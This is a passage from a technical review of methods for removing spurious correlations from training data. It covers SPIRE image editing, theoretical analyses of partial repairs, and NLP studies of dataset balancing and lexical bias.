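The two probabilities are now equal, so the spurious object no longer helps predict the label. The share of images with the main object has risen from 10% to about 13%, and the spurious object appears in about 41% of each class instead of 50%. Half of the 94 edited images contain the main object, so P(Main | Artifact) is 0.5.

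For rackets, the same calculation gives a δ of about 252, because the four groups contain about 297, 3, 5,103 and 4,597 images per 10,000 COCO photographs. Just Main grows from 3 images to about 255, nearly all of them edited from at most 297 photographs of people with rackets. Undersampling would have kept only 3 images in each group.

SPIRE caps δ at the size of the smallest group that supplies images. On the full COCO dataset, Plumb and colleagues also tried multiplying δ by factors from 0.1 to 1 and chose the best factor for each pair. This scaling again reflects their concern that too many edited images could do harm. It also means the main and spurious features need not be fully independent in the final training data.

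For a negative correlation, SPIRE pastes the spurious object into δ images from Just Main and δ images from Neither. The equation becomes

(Both + δ) / (Both + Just Spurious + 2δ) = Just Main / (Just Main + Neither).

About 4% of COCO's photographs contain a cat, but only about 1% of those with a necktie do. With these rounded figures, δ is about 10 per 10,000 photographs, so SPIRE would paste cats into 10 pictures with ties and 10 without. P(Main | pasted cat) is therefore 0.5.

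The artifacts therefore do not predict the label here, although they did with balanced classes. The same rule would not have worked with balanced classes. With p = 0.1, pasting people into equal numbers of pictures with and without rackets raises P(Main | Spurious) from 0.1 towards 0.5, but P(Main | not Spurious) is 0.9, so the two can never be equal. The rule works for ties because only about 3% of the photographs without cats contain a tie.

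### Why 0.5 and not P(Main)

If P(Main | Artifact) equalled P(Main), the artifact would be independent of the label, and using it would not help the model predict the label. Plumb and colleagues considered this option but set P(Main | Artifact) to 0.5 because that value maximises the loss of a model that relies on the artifact, so training actively discourages such reliance. They could depart from independence because they measure accuracy only on unedited photographs.

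When classes are balanced, P(Main) is 0.5 and the two options are the same. When the object is rare, their argument is weaker than it looks. A grey box does not indicate which edited pictures contain a racket, but it does distinguish edited pictures from ordinary ones. Half of the edited pictures contain a racket, compared with 3% of the ordinary ones, so a model can reduce its training loss by predicting a higher probability of a racket whenever a picture contains a box.

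However, 0.5 has a practical advantage. To match a P(Main) of 3%, SPIRE would have to cover the racket about 32 times for every time it covered a person. If each of the 297 photographs in Both could supply only one copy without its racket, SPIRE could add only about 9 copies without the person. Just Main would grow from 3 pictures to about 12, far too few to make the two features independent. Accepting an artifact that carries some information about the label lets SPIRE remove most or all of the original correlation.

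### Labels that edits cannot change

Some tasks do not allow edits that change the label. Plumb and colleagues trained a network to distinguish runways from streets, using 1,134 photographs whose captions mentioned a runway and 12,543 whose captions mentioned a street. When they removed the aeroplanes from runway photographs, the network's answer changed 50.7% of the time. Adding or removing an aeroplane does not turn a street into a runway, so the rules above do not apply.

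SPIRE instead makes one edited copy of every image, removing the spurious object if it is there and adding it if it is not. Suppose there are 100 runway images, 90 with an aeroplane, and 100 street images, 10 with one. With the edited copies added, each class has 100 images with an aeroplane and 100 without. This method gives the balanced distribution whatever the original proportions were.

However, the artifacts reproduce the old correlation. Of the 100 pictures with a grey box, 90 show runways, so P(runway | grey box) is 0.9, the same as P(runway | aeroplane) in the original data. Of the 100 pictures with a pasted aeroplane, 90 show streets. The model could replace the rule "aeroplane means runway" with "grey box means runway".

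Using equal numbers of edits in each class would balance the artifacts but leave most of the original correlation. Only 10 street photographs have an aeroplane to cover, and only 10 runway photographs lack one. With at most one edited copy per photograph, SPIRE could therefore cover aeroplanes in only 10 photographs from each class and paste them into only 10 from each. An aeroplane would then appear in 100 of 120 runway pictures and 20 of 120 street pictures. Plumb and colleagues instead prioritized making aeroplanes independent of the class, and SPIRE still greatly improved accuracy on the balanced distribution.

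### What SPIRE requires

SPIRE works with any type of model, but it has three requirements. The task must have a yes-or-no label, each image must have a yes-or-no label for the spurious feature (which doesn't have to be an object), and there must be a way to edit an image so that it moves to another group.

SPIRE edits COCO images using the outlines that annotators drew around each object. To remove an object, it either covers the object's bounding box in grey or fills its exact outline with generated background. To add one, it cuts the object out of another photograph and pastes it in at the same position. It avoids covering the main object when it adds or removes the spurious one, since hiding the main object would make the label wrong. In a tuning test, accuracy was 70.4% with grey boxes and 70.2% with generated background.

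The rules also assume that an edit moves an image to the chosen group without changing anything else that matters. A grey rectangle over a tennis player, for example, may also hide part of the court. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, examine this assumption for medical images, where features such as age and disease affect one another. They compare three ways to generate an edited image after changing one feature:

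- keep every other feature fixed
- update the other features according to their correlations in the data
- update only the features that the changed one affects, according to a diagram of causes

SPIRE's rules correspond to the first option. Updating by correlation could undo a repair. For example, if older patients in the data are more often ill, a picture edited to show an older patient might also show more disease, reproducing the correlation. But keeping everything else fixed can also be wrong if age does affect the disease. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that a realistic edit may change features that should stay the same, or preserve features that should change. Counting edited images by group would not reveal either error.

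### Editing without object outlines

Outlines are expensive to draw, and few datasets have them. Plumb and colleagues tested two variants of SPIRE that do not need them.

SPIRE-R edits the network's internal representation of an image, the list of numbers that enters its final layer. It needs only a label for whether each image contains a person. From these labels it fits a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a person from a representation r as

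1 / (1 + exp(−(w·r + b))).

SPIRE-R "removes" the person by repeatedly subtracting 0.1w from r until this probability is at most 0.0001, and "adds" one by repeatedly adding 0.1w until the probability is at least 0.9999. The final layer then trains on the edited representations. No pixels change, so there are no grey boxes, but the representation may still contain information about the person that the logistic regression does not use. On the racket task, SPIRE-R reduced the hallucination gap more than standard SPIRE did, but it reduced the recall gap less.

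SPIRE-EM uses a separate model to find the spurious object. Plumb and colleagues tried it on photographs of skin lesions, where brightly coloured stickers correlated with the diagnosis. They divided the photographs into small segments, grouped the segments into nine clusters by average colour, and looked at samples to decide which clusters were stickers. A simple classifier then assigned the remaining segments to clusters. This method found 86.7% of the stickers and was correct for 99.0% of what it marked as stickers, although they had looked at only a few segments.

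Newer segmentation models can outline an object from a text prompt. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) used one model to locate the main object by name and another to outline it. An image generator then repainted the background of each training image four times, with scenes such as a lake or a forest. Their full method also trained the network to represent the four versions similarly. It reached 92.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training. Without that extra training step it reached 89.6%, slightly below the 91.6% they list for group DRO, which needs no edited images. Automatic outlines make editing easier, but edited images may add little to a dataset that already has some examples in every group.

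Edited images matter more when a group is missing. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) removed every Waterbirds training image in which a bird appeared on the "wrong" background. Worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4% with ordinary training and 27.6% with group DRO. Their method, AutoBackSwap, reached 92.2%. They marked the bird in only 287 images, on a coarse 16-by-16 grid, and trained a small network to find the birds in the rest. The method then fills the hole left by each bird and pastes birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds.

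AutoBackSwap also avoids the problem with grey boxes on runways. The label cannot change here either, since a new background does not turn a land bird into a water bird. But the classifier trains only on composites, so knowing that a picture has been edited does not help predict its label. This makes P(Main | Artifact) equal to P(Main), the option that Plumb and colleagues rejected.

Small errors in the outlines that included some background with the bird did little harm. When the outline was too small, accuracy fell sharply, perhaps because parts of the original bird remained in the background and ended up behind birds of the other class. Filling the holes left by the birds with an average colour instead of using a generative model lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points.

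General-purpose segmentation models could remove the need for even the 287 marked images, but they would be less reliable on unusual subjects. *SAM 3* (2025), which presents a model that outlines whatever a text prompt names, reports that the model has difficulty with terms from unfamiliar domains. Roder and Schweighofer expect the same weakness on industrial and scientific images, and note that the model is about 30 times the size of their detector.

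## The case for repairing several spurious features together

SPIRE and most of the resampling schemes above balance one spurious feature at a time, which can leave others correlated with the label, such as tennis courts in photographs of rackets. Two theoretical papers give reasons to think that repairing only one feature is unsafe. In the racket example, balancing only on people could make the model rely more on courts, or could lower its accuracy on some photographs even if that reliance stays the same. Both papers use linear models small enough to work through by hand.

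### How removing one feature raises the weight on another

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, studied linear regression with fewer training examples than features, where many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. They assume that training finds the set with the smallest norm (the smallest sum of squared weights), as gradient descent tends to do. The target and each spurious feature are weighted sums of several main features. A spurious feature therefore adds no information that the main features lack, but removing it can still make the model less accurate.

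Their example has three main features and two spurious ones:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃

s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂

s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃

The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0, so s₁ and s₂ are both 1 and y is 2. A model without the spurious features needs a weight of 2 on z₁, which gives a sum of squared weights of 4. With both spurious features, it can spread the same total evenly over z₁, s₁ and s₂, so each gets a weight of 2/3 and the sum falls to 4/3. Removing s₂ leaves the total to be split between z₁ and s₁, which raises the weight on each from 2/3 to 1.

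Substituting the definitions of s₁ and s₂ shows how much weight each model implicitly gives to the main features.

| Spurious features in use | Weight on s₁ | Implied weight on z₁ | Implied weight on z₂ | Implied weight on z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ and s₂ | 2/3 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| s₁ only | 1 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| Neither | – | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| True values | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Removing only s₂ makes the model better on examples that differ mainly in z₃ but worse on examples that differ mainly in z₂, where the implied weight moves from −2 to −3 when it should be 2. Removing both spurious features avoids this trade-off because it brings both implied weights closer to 2 than they were at the start, though neither is correct.

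The general formula for the weight on spurious feature i is

wᵢ = (aᵢ − Σ wⱼcᵢⱼ) / (1 + cᵢᵢ),

where the sum runs over the other spurious features. Here aᵢ measures how far feature i and the target point the same way in the directions that the training data cover, and cᵢⱼ does the same for features i and j. In the example, a₁ = 2 and every c is 1, so w₁ = (2 − w₂)/2. This gives 2/3 when the two weights are equal and 1 when s₂ is gone. The weight rises because s₁ and s₂ are positively correlated in the training data. If c₁₂ were negative and w₂ positive, removing s₂ would lower the weight on s₁.

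Other ways of keeping the weights small also have problems. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) analyses a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which favours using few features. If a spurious feature is perfectly correlated with a main feature that nobody has labelled, this penalty may put all the weight on the spurious one. A penalty on squared weights can also shrink the weights of unlabelled main features.

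### Why balance does not settle whether removal helps

Khani and Liang proved that the relation between the spurious feature and the target does not determine whether removing the feature reduces error. For almost any list of target values and spurious values, one can build a training set and two test sets that all have exactly these values, such that removing the spurious feature lowers the error on one test set and raises it on the other. The result requires that the target and spurious values not be proportional, and that there be at least four main features and fewer examples than main features. It also covers lists in which the target and the spurious feature are independent, so even in a balanced dataset, removing the feature can either lower or raise the error.

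In one of their examples, the target is y = z₁ + z₃ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄. The training examples are (1, 0, 0, 0), with a target of 1, and (0, 1, 0, 0), with a target of 0. Since s is 1 in both, it is independent of the target. The smallest-norm model without s predicts z₁. With s, it predicts (2/3)z₁ − (1/3)z₂ + (1/3)s, giving weight to s even though s does not vary in training. The table shows their two test examples and a third added here.

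| Test example | s | Target | Prediction without s | Prediction with s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| (0, 2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| (0, −2, 1, −4) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On the first two examples, the model without s has the smaller error. If the third example replaces the first, the targets and spurious values stay the same, but the model with s has the smaller error.

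This is compatible with Makar and colleagues' theorem that the best possible classifier ignores a spurious feature once that feature is independent of the label. Khani and Liang's model is not the best possible one, because it has too few training examples to determine how the target behaves in directions the data don't cover. If the data covered every direction, the models with and without s would both predict the target exactly. Their corollary also concerns deleting a feature from the input rather than reweighting the data, so it does not prove that rebalancing fails.

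However, removing s never raises the worst-case error if s can change while the main features stay the same. Khani and Liang also propose a way to keep the accuracy of the model that uses s. They use that model to label a large set of unlabelled examples, then train a second model to reproduce those labels from the main features alone. In their theory, the second model makes the same predictions as the first as long as s keeps its usual relation to the main features, but its predictions stay the same if s changes on its own. The second model also copies the first model's mistakes, such as the weight of −3 on z₂ in the earlier example.

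### Salience, coverage and the margin rule

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) studies classification instead of regression. The labels +1 and −1 are equally common, and each image has one main feature and several spurious ones. Each feature either agrees or disagrees with the label, and the features are independent given the label. Coverage is the set of spurious features that a repair makes uninformative about the label. In this model, the repair edits every training image, setting all the covered features at random.

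The salience of a feature measures how strongly it pushes the classifier towards an answer. Its definition depends on which of two regimes applies:

- **Logistic regime:** there is unlimited training data, and every feature sometimes disagrees with the label. If a feature agrees with the label in a share ρ of the images, its salience is log(ρ / (1 − ρ)).
- **Max-margin regime:** the main feature and all uncovered spurious features agree with the label in every training image. Gradient descent then approaches the maximum-margin boundary, and the salience of a feature is the square of its magnitude in the input.

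The same rule holds in both. Alavi sorts images into groups by which spurious features disagree with the label, so k features give 2ᵏ groups. With people as the only spurious feature, Both and Neither would form one group and Just Main and Just Spurious the other. For images whose main feature points to the correct label, the margin of a group is

salience of the main feature + saliences of the uncovered spurious features that agree − saliences of the uncovered spurious features that disagree.

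The classifier is right on the group if the margin is above zero and wrong otherwise.

In the logistic regime, the saliences add because Bayes' rule adds the log-odds of features that are independent given the label. A covered feature agrees with the label half the time, so it contributes log 1 = 0. In the max-margin regime, a covered feature agrees with the label in some training images and disagrees in others. Any weight on it would bring some images closer to the boundary, so it also gets zero weight.

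Suppose the racket has a salience of 1, the person 1.5 and the tennis court 2. In the logistic regime, they then agree with the label in about 73%, 82% and 88% of the training images, respectively. The table gives the margin of each group.

| Covered | Person and court agree | Only the person disagrees | Only the court disagrees | Person and court disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
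| Person | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Court | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Person and court | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Covering the person raises the worst margin from −2.5 to −1. But it lowers the margin from 0.5 to −1 in the group where only the court disagrees, so the classifier goes from right to wrong there. This group includes photographs of somebody holding a racket in a living room. The racket and the person together outweighed the missing court before the repair, but the racket alone is too weak to do so.

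In general, covering a feature lowers the margin by that feature's salience in every group where the feature agrees with the label. The model starts to misclassify such a group exactly when the group's margin was above zero but no larger than that salience. Covering the court first would make the model misclassify a different group, the one where only the person disagrees with the label, because its margin of 1.5 is below the court's salience of 2. This is one explanation of the Whac-a-Mole effect, in which fixing one shortcut seems to make another worse.

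Worst-group accuracy, by contrast, never falls as coverage grows. The worst group is always the one where every uncovered feature disagrees, and its margin is the main feature's salience minus the sum of the uncovered saliences. Covering another feature removes a term from that sum, which raises the margin but may not raise it enough to improve accuracy. In the example, worst-group accuracy stays at zero until both features are covered, while the number of groups the classifier gets right goes from three to two and then to four. Stopping after one repair would therefore improve the worst margin but leave more groups with wrong answers than making no repair.

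Alavi's explanation differs from Khani and Liang's. In the logistic regime, covering the person does not change the weight on the court. In the max-margin regime, it multiplies all the remaining weights by the same factor, which changes no decisions. Accuracy on the living-room photographs falls because the person no longer helps to classify them, even though the classifier relies no more on the court, relative to the racket, than it did before. In Khani and Liang's example, too, the weight on z₁ rises from 2/3 to 1 along with the weight on s₁. This matters in regression, where the size of the prediction counts, but would not by itself make a classifier favour the spurious feature. A wider accuracy gap after a repair is therefore not enough to show that the classifier has come to rely more on another spurious feature.

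### When partial coverage is enough

The margin rule also implies that a repair does not have to cover every spurious feature. The classifier is right on every group if the main feature's salience is greater than the total salience of the uncovered spurious features. The smallest repair that achieves this covers the most salient spurious features first.

Suppose the main feature has a salience of 2 and four spurious features have saliences of 3, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.4. Covering the two largest spurious features is enough, because the other two add up to 1.2, which is less than the main feature's 2. Starting with the smallest would require covering all four, because the feature with a salience of 3 outweighs the main feature by itself.

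One can find the order without knowing the saliences in advance. Setting one uncovered feature at random changes nothing half the time and otherwise moves the classifier's score by twice the feature's salience (up to a common scale), so the average change is proportional to the salience. One can therefore try each candidate edit, cover the feature whose edit moves the score most on average, retrain and repeat. Covering one feature does not alter the ranking of the others, so this procedure covers them from most to least salient.

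Alavi recommends continuing until no candidate changes the score more than a harmless edit, such as a horizontal flip. This may cover more features than necessary, and each added type of edit risks introducing faulty ones. A less demanding rule is to stop when no edit changes the classifier's predicted class. In the logistic regime, this rule yields the smallest sufficient set.

In the max-margin regime, the rule that requires less work can stop too soon. Suppose the racket has a salience of 1 and the person and the court have 0.8 each. All three agree in every training image, so the score is 2.6. Changing either the person or the court lowers the score to 1, which leaves the answer the same, but changing both lowers it to −0.6, which flips the answer. Testing one object at a time would therefore find no shortcut. SPIRE's test could miss such a pair for the same reason.

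### Making the label independent of a combination

Resampling can also treat several features together, but it has to balance their combinations. Suppose a racket appears in every picture that has both a person and a court or has neither, and in no other pictures. If the four combinations of person and court are equally common, people appear in half of the pictures with rackets and half of those without, and so do courts. Each feature alone is independent of the racket label, but the two together determine it, so they form another joint cue even though no one has edited the pictures.

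In *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, Zheng and Makar (2022) apply the joint-balancing weight to the whole combination of spurious features. When there are too many combinations to count, they shuffle the labels and train a classifier to distinguish the original data from the shuffled data. They then weight each example by the classifier's odds that it came from the shuffled data.

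Balancing several features, like balancing one, requires some examples of every combination of feature values and label. Ten two-valued features and a two-valued label have 2,048 combinations. Zheng and Makar reduce this number by balancing only features that both affect the image and correlate with the label. Their example is diagnosing diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Camera quality affects the image and may differ between sick and healthy patients, so it needs balancing. Kidney disease often accompanies the eye disease, but it can be left out if it does not change the image. If only three of the ten features remain, the number of combinations falls to 16.

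Zheng and Makar identify these features with two statistical tests. If a feature is independent of the label given all the other labelled features, they drop it. For the rest, they test whether the image still carries information about the feature once the label and the other features are known. Their goal is stricter than Alavi's sufficient coverage because they drop only features that cannot act as shortcuts, whereas Alavi would leave weak shortcuts in place if the main feature can outweigh them.

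### What the linear model assumes

The least realistic assumption in Alavi's model is that spurious features are independent given the label. A photograph of a racket is probably more likely to show a player if it also shows a court. In the extreme case, people and courts always appear together and jointly contribute a salience of 2. If they had the same magnitude, a smallest-norm model would give each a salience of 1. Randomizing whether people appear would then raise the court's salience to 2, and the worst margin would stay at 1 − 2 = −1 instead of rising. The model's reliance would actually have moved from people to courts, as in Khani and Liang's account.

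The model also assumes that the repair edits every image. If random edits covered the court in only half of the images, the court's presence would still agree with the label 69% of the time, for a salience of about 0.8 instead of 0. SPIRE avoids this by choosing which images to edit, but its calculation balances only one spurious feature.

The max-margin regime also assumes a solution that Hill and colleagues' networks had not reached even after long training. Experiments are needed to determine whether the margin rule describes trained networks, and both papers include tests of their theories on networks.

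### The price of ignoring spurious features

Even a perfect repair can lower accuracy if the main feature is noisy. When a racket is small or half hidden, a person nearby is useful evidence that it is there, as long as the old correlation holds. Khani and Liang name noisy or incomplete main features as one known reason why removing spurious features lowers accuracy. Another is that the removal may damage the main features.

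The racket example shows how large the harm can be. With saliences of 1, 1.5 and 2, any two features outweigh the third, so the unrepaired classifier predicts the class that most of the features indicate. The figures below are for the logistic regime and include images whose main feature is misleading.

| Test data | Nothing covered | Person and court covered |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlations as in training | 90.9% | 73.1% |
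| Person and court independent of the label | 61.6% | 73.1% |
| Person and court always disagree with the label | 0% | 73.1% |

The repaired classifier has the same accuracy in all three cases because it uses only the racket. Whether this stability is worth losing 18 points of accuracy on familiar data depends on how likely the correlations are to change. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) derives a similar trade-off for settings where people change their features in response to a classifier. Ignoring spurious features loses information, but using them causes errors when their relation to the label changes, so the case for ignoring them is stronger when that change is larger.

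Noise may also prevent a network from learning the main feature well. *Freeze then Train* (2022) found that ordinary training did not preserve the main features when they were noisier than the spurious ones. Refitting the final layer would then have less information about the main features to use.

### Why training data cannot reveal every shortcut

Repairing all the spurious features requires knowing which ones they are, and the training data alone cannot settle this. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with images of digits, where the shape agrees with the label in 75% of cases and the colour in 85%. Two different processes could have produced exactly the same data:

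- The label depends on the shape and matches it 75% of the time. The colour is spurious, and matches the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other.
- The label depends on the colour and matches it 85% of the time. The shape is spurious, and matches the label 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other.

In both cases, shape and colour both agree with the label in 63.75% of the images, only the shape does in 11.25%, only the colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. No algorithm given only the pooled images and labels can determine which process produced them. Lin and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity arises much more generally. Alavi adds that, in the two-feature case, any classifier's accuracies on the group where the features conflict sum to 100% across the two interpretations, so a repair that raises accuracy under one interpretation lowers it by the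 same amount under the other.

A record of which half each image belonged to would resolve the ambiguity by showing which feature's relation to the label had changed. Lin and colleagues suggest that the time or place of collection can sometimes serve this purpose.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, proved for a linear model that no amount of data, even from several sources, is enough to identify the main feature if the spurious correlation is the same in every source. Their general condition for identifying it requires every spurious direction to vary between sources. This takes at least one more source than there are spurious directions, although fewer may be enough if the problem has a simpler structure. They also constructed cases where an exhaustive search would find the main feature from a moderate amount of data, but no fast algorithm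 could. That result depends on an unproved assumption that a related search problem is hard.

Alavi's method gets its extra information from the edits, because a person or another model has to judge that replacing a tennis court leaves the label unchanged. Its stopping rule can therefore cover every spurious feature that the candidate edits change, but not a feature that nobody has thought to edit.

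## The case that independence in the data is the wrong test

The methods described so far try to make the label independent of one or more spurious features. Researchers who work on language have argued that nobody can fully achieve this independence and that achieving it would not be enough. Khani and Liang's corollary about balanced data had already suggested this, but the argument from language is based on how words work. A person in a photograph does not change whether there is a racket in it, whereas the word "not" can turn a positive review into a negative one. "Not" may also correlate with a label because of the habits of the people who wrote the examples, and balancing does not distinguish this correlation from the one that comes from the word's meaning.

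### Every single-word correlation as spurious

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) sets the strictest standard of independence. It defines a competency problem as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means P(y | x) = 0.5 for every word x. Film reviews that contain "amazing" are usually positive, but the word can be negated or sarcastic, so a competent reader does not judge a review by that word alone. On this view, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, even if the word's meaning explains it. Gardner and colleagues accept that using "amazing" helps a system that only has to classify real reviews accurately, but they are concerned with whether the system understands how people express sentiment.

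They also show why datasets depart from this standard. Suppose that people collect examples from an unbiased source but reject a negative example containing "amazing" with probability r. For every positive example with the word, 1 − r negative ones remain, so

P(positive | amazing) = 1 / (2 − r).

If r is 0.1, this is about 0.526. Collecting more data in the same way does not bring the figure closer to 0.5, but it makes the deviation easier to detect. If p is the observed share of positive labels among n examples with the word, the test statistic is

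z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n).

When the share is 0.526, z is about 0.5 for 100 examples and 5.3 for 10,000. Larger datasets therefore contain more words with a detectable correlation. SNLI, which has about 550,000 sentence pairs and the same three labels as MultiNLI, contains many such words, including ordinary ones like "for" and "to".

The researchers tested whether models learn these correlations by giving one-word inputs to a network trained on SNLI. For each label, the average probability the network assigned to it was 7.9 to 14.7 points higher for the 50 words most strongly associated with that label than for the 50 least associated. One-word inputs are very unnatural, so the network may treat the same words differently in full sentences.

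### Too little balance and too much

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) extends this argument into a case against balancing. Its example is a training set of four short reviews.

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' standard. But a model can get all four reviews right by memorising the word pairs, without learning that "not" reverses what follows. Such a model would classify "not very good" as positive, because the phrase contains "very good", and would have no basis for classifying "good" alone.

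Balancing the pairs too would prevent this, but "very good" would then have to be labeled negative as often as positive, and a model could no longer learn anything about sentiment from the reviews. In general, if the longest text has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words leaves nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some level in between would remove all the spurious correlations and keep enough of the useful ones.

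*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a small grammar to show that even single words are hard to balance. Suppose that positive reviewers write "is great" with probability a and "isn't disappointing" otherwise, while negative reviewers write "is disappointing" with probability b and "isn't great" otherwise. Negation is independent of the label only if a = b, and the adjective is independent of the label only if a = 1 − b. Both conditions hold only when a and b are 0.5.

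Real reviewers probably prefer the direct wording. If a and b are both 0.9, "great" appears in 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones. Resampling the negative reviews until b is 0.1 would make "great" equally common in positive and negative reviews, but negation would become newly correlated with the label, appearing in 90% of negative reviews and 10% of positive ones.

Eisenstein also points out that whether a word is independent of the label doesn't determine whether changing the word would change the label. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" correlates with positive reviews, but replacing it with "sushi" would not change the sentiment. When a and b are 0.5, "great" is independent of the label, even though replacing it with "disappointing" would reverse the sentiment. Identifying the harmful features therefore requires knowledge of the task, not just correlations.

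Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that some correlations are worth learning. Readers rely on defaults when the context is incomplete, for example that a person who receives a gift is happy. Models could not learn such defaults from fully balanced data. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather give models more examples of negation, sarcasm and similar contexts, and let them abstain when a text is ambiguous. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where they see good reason to discourage the default. They also agree that balancing can remove some harmful correlations, but argue against using it to remove all of them.

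### Reweighting thousands of words at once

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried to balance almost every common word. They used SNLI, MultiNLI, QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and QQP (whether two questions are duplicates). For each dataset, they took the words that occurred in at least 100 examples and looked for example weights that would give every label the same total weight among the examples containing each word. If K is the number of labels and q(y | x) is the weighted share of label y among examples with word x, the weights minimise

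Σ (q(y | x) − 1/K)²,

summed over all words and labels.

The word "nobody" shows how demanding this is. In SNLI's training data, 2,368 examples with that word are contradictions and 13 are not. To balance it, those 13 would need two thirds of the total weight given to examples with the word, so each would count about 360 times as much as each contradiction. The same weights also have to balance thousands of other words.

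The table gives the average gap between each label's share and the share that label would have if the word, or pair of adjacent words, were uninformative. The figures for pairs come from 200 randomly chosen pairs in each dataset.

| Dataset | Words balanced | Word gap before | Word gap after | Pair gap before | Pair gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
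| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |
| MultiNLI | 6,854 | 0.022 | 0.084 | – | – |

Reweighting reduced the single-word gap by about 30% on SNLI and 70% on QNLI and QQP. It failed on MultiNLI, where the gap was already small, so the researchers did not train any models on that dataset.

They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, three times on each version of the other datasets. To measure bias, they took test examples containing the words most associated with each label, up to 50 per label. A biased model should be more accurate when such a word appears with its usual label than when it appears with another. A permutation test gives the probability of an accuracy difference at least as large as the one observed if the model's errors were distributed at random.

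Reweighting raised the largest p-value in the three runs from 2.2 × 10⁻²³ to 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ on SNLI and from 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ on QQP, so the evidence of bias was weaker but still very strong. The evidence disappeared only on QNLI, where p-values ranged from 0.006 to 0.053 before reweighting and from 0.26 to 0.76 after.

The remaining bias might have come from RoBERTa's earlier training on other text, so Serrano and colleagues also trained smaller networks from scratch. All of these were still biased after reweighting, with p-values below 10⁻⁹. On QQP, the evidence of bias was stronger than before reweighting.

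Word pairs are one possible explanation. Reweighting made them more informative about the label in all three datasets, and the pair gap doubled on SNLI, so a model could recover the old associations through pairs. The researchers measured this in the data but did not test whether the trained models relied more on pairs. On QNLI, the pair gap grew while the fine-tuned models' bias fell below what the test could detect. The researchers also suggest that the unusual examples are too few and too similar to teach the model much, however heavily they are weighted, and that some are of poor quality.

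The experiment is good evidence that reweighting thousands of words is difficult and leaves bias behind, but weaker evidence about what independence would achieve, because more than two thirds of the original gap remained on SNLI. The p-values measure the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the accuracy difference. If examples with unusual labels are harder, a model could also do worse on them without relying on the word.

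### Features that are irrelevant and features that are necessary

Some of the disagreement comes from using one name for two kinds of feature. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate them with two probabilities, which they borrow from the theory of causation:

- **Probability of necessity:** among examples that have the feature and label y, the probability that the label would no longer be y if the feature changed.
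- **Probability of sufficiency:** among examples that have neither the feature nor label y, the probability that adding the feature would make the label y.

They call a feature spurious if its probability of sufficiency is below 1, which covers nearly every feature in language. The probability of necessity divides spurious features into irrelevant and necessary ones. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant, since changing it would not affect the sentiment. "Not" is often necessary for a contradiction. If one sentence states that a sum will grow and the other that it will not, deleting "not" removes the contradiction. But the word is not sufficient for a contradiction, since "the man is famous" and "the man is not famous" are both neutral given only that the man plays the guitar.

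Joshi and colleagues compared an irrelevant feature with a necessary one on MultiNLI. The irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to 25% of the examples, 90% of them neutral. The necessary feature was word overlap, which usually accompanies entailment. They counted a pair as high overlap if more than 80% of the words in the second sentence were also in the first, and as low overlap if fewer than 20% were.

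They equalised the labels within each group, trained RoBERTa on one group and tested it on both. When they grouped examples by whether they contained "!!", accuracy was similar on both groups. When they grouped pairs by overlap, models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially when the right answer was entailment, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training. The two groups seem to require different knowledge. A high-overlap pair may only require knowing that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

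A gap between groups can therefore remain even if the model has no shortcut, which makes it harder to judge a repair by such gaps. But the experiment is more extreme than ordinary balancing, because each model was trained on only one of the groups.

The researchers also measured how easily a simple classifier could read each feature from the network's internal representation. After balancing, the score for "!!" fell from 47.6 to 10.2, while the score for overlap hardly changed, from 3.5 to 3.6. Erasing overlap from the representation sharply reduced accuracy on high-overlap pairs that were not entailments, while erasing "!!" did little harm. A model that still represents a necessary feature after balancing may therefore be using it properly.

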